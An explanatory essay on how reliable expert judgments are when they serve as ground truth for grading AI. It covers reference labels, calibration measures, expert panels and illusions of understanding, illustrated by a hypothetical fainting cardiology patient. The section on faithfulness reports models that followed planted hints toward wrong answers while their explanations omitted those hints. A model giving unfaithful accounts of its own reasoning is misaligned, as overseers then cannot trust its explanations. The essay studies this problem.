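# Calibrating Expert Judgment Used as Ground Truth for AI Oversight

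## How expert judgment becomes the standard for grading AI

To grade an AI system, an evaluator compares its output with an answer or standard treated as correct, which researchers call the ground truth. For some tasks a machine can supply it, for example by running a program or checking a proof. For many others no such check exists, so the evaluator asks an expert. The expert's response (an answer, a score, a choice between two outputs, or a rule for marking) is called a reference label. The evaluator then treats the label as true, so any mistake in it carries into the grades. Calibrating expert judgment means finding out how often such labels are right and how closely the experts' confidence matches their accuracy. The hardest labels to check rest on mechanism beliefs, which are beliefs about why or how something happens. For example, an expert can correctly predict that a patient will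 faint again but be wrong about the cause.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old man faints while climbing stairs. A language model reads his medical notes and replies that he has severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. It explains that the valve could not pass more blood when his leg muscles needed it, so his blood pressure fell. A cardiologist then grades the reply.

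### Why evaluators turn to experts

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, met this difficulty when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. There was no answer key, so METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and judged none useful.

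Some outcomes also arrive too late to use for grading. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to invented mental health messages. They had nothing firmer than opinion to rely on, because the consequences of such a reply unfold over months and years, no biological test can settle disagreements between raters, and the same reply may help one person and harm another for reasons the rater cannot see. The fainting man is an easier case, since an ultrasound scan can measure his valve this afternoon. But it will take years to learn whether the model's advice served him well, and by then nobody may be using that model.

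Many medical benchmarks still use exam questions with known answers, but exams are a poor guide to practice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which a frontier model's exam results only weakly predicted its results on real cases, and in which the ranking of models could reverse when the cases came from health records. This pushes evaluators towards open-ended work and the reasoning behind it, which somebody has to read and judge.

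Demand for expert judgment has created an industry. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them," 2026) explains that a computer can run code to see whether it works, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what makes work good. On one project, contractors wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for an ideal answer.

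### Four forms of reference label

The simplest way to use expert judgment as a standard is an answer key. The cardiologist writes "severe aortic stenosis", and a program marks whether each model's answer matches. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, works this way. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of its questions to score three commercial models from 2025, which got between 86 and 92 right. Answer keys are also used in experiments on oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work that is hard to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) took 1,918 sentences from a model's replies, each with a "golden" label of accurate or inaccurate from high-quality human raters, and measured how often other people, an AI fact-checker and mixtures of the two matched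 those labels. Sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model, also use experts' answers as the standard.

A rating puts a number on quality. For example, the cardiologist might give the model's explanation four out of five. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate replies to patients' questions from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The simplest rating has two values, safe and unsafe. Developers use it to train safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Jafari and colleagues give Llama Guard as an example.

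To give a preference, the cardiologist compares two write-ups of the same patient and picks the better one, without having to say how good either is. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, uses preferences from specialists in each occupation, who ranked unlabelled work by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluators can also derive preferences from ratings, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does with researchers' scores for AI safety proposals. In training, developers collect many human preferences, use them to train a reward model that predicts which output a person would prefer, and then adjust the main model to score well by those predictions. The actual condition of the patient's valve affects this process only through the raters' choices.

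A written criterion is a rule that a grader, often another model, applies to many outputs. The cardiologist might write "recommends an ultrasound of the heart within days: 5 points" and "tells the patient to wait for another faint: minus 5". Jiang and colleagues describe HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria, each with its own weight, which is negative for harmful content. A grader can apply criteria written in an hour to thousands of replies, but one bad criterion can then mismark thousands. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that the example answers experts wrote for HealthBench do not score highly under the benchmark's own expert-written criteria. Both are expert labels for the same questions, so at least one of them must be an incomplete guide to a good answer.

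### Three questions about one explanation

The cardiologist can ask whether the diagnosis is right, whether the stated mechanism is true of this patient, and whether the model relied on that mechanism to reach the diagnosis. A single mark out of five combines her answers to all three questions, even though her evidence for each is quite different.

She can check the diagnosis against the scan, which shows how far the valve opens and how fast blood moves through it. If she graded the reply before the scan, it can show that she was wrong.

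The mechanism is harder to verify. A narrow valve can cause fainting in several ways. Besides the one in the model's reply, a reflex can slow the heart and widen the blood vessels, or the heart's rhythm can briefly fail. The valve looks the same on the scan in every case. She should not make him climb the stairs again to find out, because exercise tests are risky for patients whose narrow valve already causes symptoms. A rhythm monitor helps only if he faints while wearing it. If surgeons replace the valve and the faints stop, that would suggest the valve was involved, but not how. So her verdict rests mostly on the physiology she learned and the patients she remembers, and it could be wrong without anyone ever finding out.

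She has almost no evidence about the model's actual reason for its diagnosis. If the referral letter was addressed to a valve clinic, and the model took the diagnosis from that line and then wrote a textbook account of stenosis, its reply would read exactly the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The cardiologist's approval measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot measure anything more, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one. They also rule out grading explanations against answer keys, because an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. If a model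 misread the man's faint as epilepsy and correctly reported which line of the notes had led it there, its explanation would be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) draws the same distinction and warns of the opposite case, a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced the prediction. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning can be a valid path to the answer without being the computation that produced it.

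Researchers can still study faithfulness, but they have to run experiments on the model because, as Jiang and colleagues put it, checklists verify what an output states and not why. An engineer could delete the clinic's address from the letter and run the model again. Afolabi and colleagues instead added a line to each exam question that named a wrong option as correct. The three models then chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it in about half of cases. A physician who saw only the explanations would usually have had no sign of the hint.

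Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the passages the models had cited as steps in their reasoning. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. That figure probably understates how much the steps mattered, because an answer could stay the same either when the removed step did nothing or when the remaining text repeated its information.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small models. In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel. The model chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts in support. Deleting the vessel changed the answer, but deleting the jaw and palate findings did not. A cardiologist could well have accepted those findings as good reasons. One weakness in the scoring is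 that two of the three concepts they count as having driven the answer are the syndrome and the hormone deficiency. These are conclusions, and it is hard to see what deleting them from a case history would involve.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models. Asking clinicians for a rating does not avoid this problem. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of explanations for faithfulness, with the underlying analyses open in a separate window. Their agreement was slightly below chance, at −0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement reflects rating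 habits, since one rater declared a tie on 45 of 50 pairs and another never did.

### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. If the cardiologist diagnoses 100 patients and later tests confirm 80 of the diagnoses, her accuracy is 80%. A model's published accuracy is usually the share of its answers that match the reference labels, which is slightly different from the share that are right. Jain and colleagues report 87.7% for their AI fact-checker and 75.1% for the average unaided rater, both measured against other people's labels.

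Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the cardiologist says she is 90% sure of each of 50 diagnoses. If 45 are correct, she is well calibrated at that confidence level, and if only 35 are, she is overconfident. A colleague who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but is a worse diagnostician than the cardiologist in either case.

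Agreement is how often experts give the same judgment. Evaluators can compute it without knowing the truth, which makes it the easiest of the three to report. The specialists in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. Raw percentages of this kind flatter the raters, because two people who marked yes or no at random would still match on about half the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

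κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When non-experts re-marked 367 of the items that experts had judged for another benchmark, *Rubricon* found 64% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.281. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

Kappa does not detect an error that the experts share. For example, two cardiologists might sort 100 patients by whether a heart valve is severely narrowed. Both learned to go by the pressure difference across the valve, which is normally high when the narrowing is severe. But 30 of the patients have severe narrowing and heart muscle too weak to build up that pressure. Their readings are modest, so both doctors mark them as not severe. A CT scan that measures calcium in the valve later shows the mistake.

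| Verdicts | Patients | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say severe | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Both say not severe | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| They differ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two experts agree on 95 of the 100 patients, with a kappa of about 0.90, but neither can be right about more than 70. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would be marked wrong on at least 30 of them if it were graded against either expert. The experts' agreement would still be 95% if all 95 of their shared diagnoses were wrong.

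Agreement on an answer also doesn't establish agreement on the reasons. Bolla and colleagues found that two models gave the same answer on 94% of exam questions but shared only 9.3% of the concepts they cited. The measure is too unstable to show that the two models reasoned differently, because when either model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 6% or 7% between runs.

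### Facts and values

Calibration requires a fact that makes the judgment right or wrong, even if nobody ever learns it. There are facts about whether the man's valve is severely narrowed, how he came to faint, and what the model relied on, although Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure the last by degrees than as a yes or no. Somebody could therefore, in principle, count how often the cardiologist is right when she says she is 80% sure of any of these.

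Other parts of her grade don't rest on such a fact. She may think the reply too blunt for a frightened man, or think that a few more active years are worth the risk of an operation. The weights on written criteria are also, at least in part, judgments of this kind. Jiang and colleagues describe a set of 184 clinician-written criteria on which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items and only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. A model's overall mark depends heavily on how much more the critical items count. Data on harm can inform that weighting, but somebody still has to decide how much worse one omission is than another. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed differed in this way. One orientation was to put safety first, another was to put keeping the person engaged first, and a third was to start from the person's culture.

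Many labels mix the two kinds of judgment. "Unsafe" combines a forecast of harm with a view about how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator can ask the cardiologist separately how likely the man is to faint again within a year if he follows this advice, and how high a chance she would accept. After a year, his record will count for or against her forecast, and the records of many patients will show whether her forecasts are calibrated. No outcome will show that the acceptable chance was 5% rather than 10%. She could instead predict how many of her colleagues would approve of the reply, and a survey could score that prediction. The score would measure how well she knows opinion in cardiology, which may itself be wrong about the facts, as it was for the 30 patients with weak hearts.

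## How well experts judge their own certainty

One outcome reveals almost nothing about calibration. If a cardiologist puts a patient's chance of fainting again at 30% and the patient does faint, 30% may still have been the right figure. Researchers therefore collect many of an expert's judgments, group them by stated confidence, and count how many in each group came true.

### Measuring calibration

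A reliability curve plots those counts, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of judgments that proved right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated expert's points lie on the diagonal. If only 70% of the diagnoses the cardiologist is 90% sure of prove correct, she is overconfident, and her point falls well below the diagonal. Points based on only a few judgments can be far off by chance.

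The Brier score reduces the whole record to one number. For each forecast, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, squares the result, and then averages over all forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, use a version that doubles every score.) Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The score also splits into parts:

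Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here nₖ of the N forecasts gave the probability pₖ, oₖ is the share of those that came true, and o is the share of all N that came true. The sum containing pₖ is the calibration error. The subtracted sum is resolution, which grows as the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The remaining term, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

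Suppose three doctors each forecast whether 100 patients will faint again within a year, and 30 do. One doctor gives every patient a 30% chance. The other two pick out the same 50 patients as high-risk. Of those 50, 25 faint, compared with 5 of the remaining 50.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
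| 10% for low risk, 50% for high risk | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 10% for low risk, 90% for high risk | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The doctor who said 90% sorted the patients exactly as well as the one who said 50%, but her overconfidence gave her a worse score than the doctor who did no sorting. Roger Cooke, who devised the Classical Model for scoring experts, objects in Resources that the Brier score confounds accuracy about uncertainty with informativeness. Splitting the score partly addresses his objection, but it requires many forecasts at each probability, which a panel that answers ten questions cannot provide.

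When the answer is a number, experts usually give a range. A 90% interval runs from a value the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high to one with a 5% chance of being too low. Nine in ten of a calibrated expert's intervals should contain the truth. Suppose only 5 of 10 do. If each interval really had an independent 10% chance of missing, the probability of five or more misses would be

Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016

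or 0.16%. About one calibrated expert in 600 would do that badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, work through the milder cases: three or more misses would happen to a calibrated expert 7% of the time, and four or more about 1%. These figures are not the probability that the expert is calibrated, which also depends on how common calibrated experts are.

### The record of professional panels

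The largest body of data comes from studies that governments, companies and research bodies commissioned because they needed the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compiles 49 such studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields. The subjects include volcanic hazards, sea-level rise, haemophilia, air traffic controllers' errors and food prices after Brexit. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the European Commission, the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the clients for the earlier studies.

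Organisers checked the experts' credentials before admitting them. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, researchers found nine academics, consultants and government scientists by searching the scientific literature and asking senior colleagues for names. The nine answered 41 questions about the damage the species had done or would do, plus 13 seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. One was how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, a figure that federal agencies had not yet released.

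In another study, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts were told that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and estimated how many contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. For each question an expert typically states three values: one with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and one with a 95% chance of being too high. Some studies interview experts one at a time, while in others the panel meets and talks before each member answers alone.

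The analyst counts how many true values fall in each of the four ranges that the three numbers mark out, then uses the counts to compute the expert's statistical accuracy, a p-value for the hypothesis that the stated probabilities are correct. Only 140 of the 530 experts pass at the 5% level, according to the supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. The other 390, about three-quarters, fail, whereas only roughly 27 would fail by chance if all 530 were calibrated.

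Colson and Cooke had earlier found that 87 of 320 experts (27%) passed in the 33 studies that ran up to March 2015. About a third of the 320 scored below 0.0001. The later collection includes these studies, so the two results are not independent. But in the 16 newer studies alone, about 53 of some 210 experts passed, which is again a quarter.

An expert can get a failing score without being overconfident. If her intervals caught all ten true values but those values all lay below her median, she would fail because she consistently guessed too high. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five tests to the same 49 studies and found that the tests detect different faults. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the expected and observed distributions. That gap tends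 to lie near the median, so the test easily misses intervals that are too narrow. The standard test does not share this weakness, but its p-values are only approximate when an expert answers few questions.

Passing is also weak evidence of calibration. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 65% chance of missing three or fewer of ten questions. In a simple count of hits, that is too few misses to reject calibration at the 5% level. Some of the 140 who passed are probably also overconfident.

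It is less clear whether the three-quarters figure applies to experts in general. The panels are not a random sample of any profession, and analysts pick questions that the experts cannot answer from memory. Many scientists are also not used to stating percentiles, so some may have a sound sense of their own uncertainty but translate it badly into numbers. No study can separate a poor sense of uncertainty from poor translation because, as Colson and Cooke note, the only way to learn an expert's true beliefs is to elicit them. Cooke is an author of all these analyses of his own method, although the data are public.

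### Weather forecasters, clinicians and political experts

Some professions judge their own certainty far better. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described American programmes in which weather forecasters gave probabilities for rain or snow and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters can do this reliably, meaning that their probabilities match how often the events occur, as measured by a reliability curve.

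Experts have a much poorer record in clinical and political prediction, though most of the research measures accuracy rather than calibration. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reviews this research. One meta-analysis covered 136 comparisons between human judges, most of them clinicians, and a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63, the humans were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

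Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army and feeling sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each new candidate. This is one man's recollection, but it describes a kind of overconfidence that accuracy figures alone cannot show.

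Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but mostly agreed. In their account, skill requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that help predict what happens next, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive, even though they could not at first explain how. Babies who are falling ill show early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and soon learned which ones were sick. Stock pickers get plenty of practice but have few valid cues to learn from, because prices already reflect public information.

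Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

The conditions apply to individual tasks, not whole professions. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People often don't notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is weak and redundant.

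*Expertise in Decision Making*, a later review by Larrick and Feiler, also says that expertise requires a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback. This account fits the panel results reasonably well. A weather forecaster repeatedly states a probability and learns the outcome within days, while a volcanologist may never before have written down a 90% interval and then found out whether it contained the true value.

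Kahneman and Klein's argument can be circular. They infer that long-range politics is unpredictable partly from the failure of Tetlock's experts, then explain that failure by the unpredictability. Formulas partly solve this problem, because a formula that beats chance shows that valid cues exist, whether or not people have learned them. The argument is also about intuition, and an expert who works slowly through the evidence may do better than it implies.

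### Whether status identifies the better judges

If calibrated experts are a minority, an evaluator may want to find them by reputation rather than by testing everyone. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this approach in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. Next, they answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and tried again.

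People largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most participants had only heard each other speak for about a minute. Colleagues also gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But those ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Their correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive number means that better-regarded experts were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

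That is weaker evidence than a finding of no relationship, because even the largest workshop had only 25 people, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.4. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds, so status may help a little. Burgman and colleagues also scored best guesses, not confidence. Their case against seniority is indirect because the accuracy correlations they report are for peer ratings.

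Colson and Cooke cite a 2013 study in which experts' rankings of one another corresponded poorly to their measured performance. They also report that weighting experts by scientific citations can produce combined estimates with unacceptably low statistical accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill and sorted them into five groups, in rough order of how strongly they predict it. Measures of past accuracy ranked first, and measures of expertise, which include education, publications, self-rated knowledge and knowledge-test scores, ranked last. Much of this evidence comes from forecasting tournaments on world events, where specialist training may matter less than it does in cardiology.

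Closeness to the group's answers came second in that ranking. This measure could appeal to anyone who grades AI systems because it doesn't require known outcomes. It would fail for the two cardiologists who misread the same 30 patients, because each would look excellent when compared with the other.

Past accuracy can only help if differences between experts last. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per panel, to see how much experts would differ by luck. In 20 of the 49 real panels, the average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels, so the differences are real. But in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that, across 6,761 forecasts, the questions accounted for more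 of the variation than the experts did. An expert with a good record on one set of questions could still do badly on a harder set.

### The position of someone grading AI outputs

How well a grader meets the conditions for skill depends on what she is judging. The cardiologist is most likely to judge the diagnosis well, because valve disease produces regular signs and years of scans have shown her which of her diagnoses were wrong. Her judgment of the mechanism has had much less correction, because scans do not settle it. Nothing in her career has taught her to tell whether the model relied on the reasons it gave, so Kahneman and Klein's account would predict poor judgment there.

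Clinicians who grade AI responses also lose some of the feedback they get from treating patients. The psychiatrists who rated replies to invented mental health messages had no patient outcomes to learn from. Similarly, a specialist who ranks two reports for a benchmark does not see how a client would have fared by relying on either one. Graders may get plenty of practice, but without feedback on outcomes, it mainly makes them faster and more consistent.

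A project could compare each grader's judgments with her colleagues' and correct graders who differ from the group. That feedback would be quick and clear, but it would train graders to agree with one another, even on mistakes the whole group makes.

The cues may not stay valid either. A grader might learn that one model's wrong answers tend to be vague, then meet a newer model whose wrong answers are precise and well organised. If confidence depends on how coherent an account is, she would also be overconfident in her verdict on the newer model's answers. This is an inference from research on other tasks, and the size of the effect could differ considerably between fields such as radiology and law.

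Checking graders' calibration would require them to state their confidence, which a mark of four out of five does not do. A cardiologist, for example, would have to estimate the probability that a diagnosis is right before the scan, for enough patients to plot a calibration curve.

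## How reliable experts' beliefs about mechanisms are

A cardiologist gets little feedback on her beliefs about mechanisms, so her confidence in a belief depends largely on how well she feels she understands the mechanism. Psychologists have tested that feeling by asking people to write down their explanations.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which they named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work, answered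 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

The later ratings were lower by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49, calculated from two of the original studies). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain the whole effect.

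A drop in self-ratings does not by itself prove that the first rating was wrong, because people may have interpreted the question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio carries the sound. Likewise, a participant might first rate how well she can use a zip, and later rate how well she can explain one. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also suggest that ambiguous instructions may produce part of the effect.

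Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to become less extreme when people repeat them. This is a weak rival explanation for the drop in ratings, because it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones. It would reduce the average only if experimenters had picked items that participants rated unusually highly the first time. Wilson also describes a finding that is harder to dismiss. Meyers and colleagues found that people who merely copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, though by less than people who wrote their own.

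People's written explanations are better evidence of the illusion than changes in their ratings. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly.

The kind of explanation also matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* cites an experiment by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman on political policies. Participants who explained in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views, while those who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not become more moderate. Many grading forms ask experts to justify a score, which is closer to listing reasons. If the result carries over to experts, a cardiologist could justify her score without noticing a gap in her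 account of how a narrow valve causes fainting. Writing out each step might expose the gap.

### Whether expertise protects against the illusion

Experts know more than the participants in most of these experiments, but they may also be more confident in their knowledge. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that expertise increased people's confidence that they could explain a wide variety of phenomena, and that they were then surprised by the limits of their explanations. Participants with more education accurately judged how well they could explain everyday topics, such as how wifi works, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied. Gaviria and Corredor give the laws of thermodynamics and object-oriented programming as examples.

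Fisher and Keil think this happens because people forget the details of a subject without realising how much they have forgotten. A cardiologist might remember once understanding how pressure sensors in the heart can trigger a faint, and assume they still do. Pressure to seem competent could also make people overestimate what they know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger for topics people thought they ought to understand, but in their 2024 experiment with 255 students, this sense of obligation had no direct effect.

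The trained people in Fisher and Keil's comparison were graduates who may not have used their subject for years. A practicing medical specialist thinks through some mechanisms every day but may not have thought about others since medical school. If forgetting explains overconfidence, hers should vary from one mechanism to the next, and a high level of general expertise won't show which mechanisms she is overconfident about.

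Research scientists have gaps in their understanding too. Keil describes studies in which psychologists observed laboratories at work and found scientists relying on hunches, loose analogies and rough outlines that skipped over unknown details. The laboratories still made major discoveries. Keil attributes the success of science partly to scientists' skill in relying on one another. For example, most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become images, and trust colleagues who know more. An expert's explanation can therefore contain steps she borrowed from other specialists and could not defend on her own. When she marks a model's explanation as correct, she may also be vouching for steps like these.

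Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that accurate predictions make this worse. In one of their examples, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton was asked whether someone is most likely to roll at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that the first was most likely, at about 67%. But he also gave a verbal reason that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem, so anyone who checked only his answer would have overestimated his understanding.

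In a reply titled *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) objects that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. He would keep the word for cases such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or do not know where their explanation stops applying. This correction is fair, because a cardiologist who leaves out the chemistry of heart muscle is mistaken only if she thinks her account covers it. Heck also suggests that scientists can agree more easily on which explanations are almost certainly wrong than on which is best. If so, experts would be more dependable when they reject a model's explanation than when they approve it, but Heck offers no data on this.

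Expertise may not help at all with some questions. *Uncertainty in experts’ judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes* concludes that experts who explain an animal's behaviour from anecdotes do no better than lay people. Nobody has an independent record of what the animals were thinking, so the comparison cannot show how often either group was right.

### How well people know the causes of their own judgments

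An expert who justifies a rating, or writes criteria for others to apply, is making a claim about a different mechanism, the process by which she reaches her own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to such processes. In their best-known study, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

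Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed other researchers' experiments, including one by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones, with no sense of having changed their minds.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their judgments by asking what would plausibly cause a judgment like that. They are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Medical training would give a cardiologist better theories of what should influence a diagnosis, but not necessarily better knowledge of what influenced her own. She might sincerely report that she relied on the sound of the heart, even though the name of the clinic on the referral letter had swayed her.

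To study this in professionals, researchers compare what experts say they rely on with what their decisions reveal. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* describes the method for doctors. A doctor judges a series of cases that differ in several pieces of information, or cues, and the researcher uses regression to estimate how strongly each cue influenced the judgments. *Determinants of linear judgment* gives the underlying model, which for k cues is

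judgment = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Each X is the value of a cue, each β is the weight the doctor gives it, and ε is the part of the judgment the weighted cues do not explain. The researcher then compares these fitted weights with the weights the doctor says she uses.

Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, made this comparison for 13 stockbrokers. Brokers who had been in the business longer described their own weights less accurately. Thirteen people are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that experience improves self-knowledge.

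Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, showed 32 British family doctors sets of weights describing their own and other doctors' prescribing, and asked them to pick out their own. The doctors were no better at recognising the weights they had stated than the weights researchers had fitted to their decisions. If the doctors' only problem were not knowing how they really prescribed, they should have recognised their stated weights more easily, so some of the difficulty may lie in thinking about medical decisions as lists of weights.

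Critics have also attacked Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and argues that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain the data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have misunderstood what introspection should be able to detect.

The strongest contrary data come from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted cues, as in the equation above, but only 40% of the participants in this study chose that way. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. If a researcher fits the wrong model to someone's decisions, that person's accurate self-description can look mistaken.

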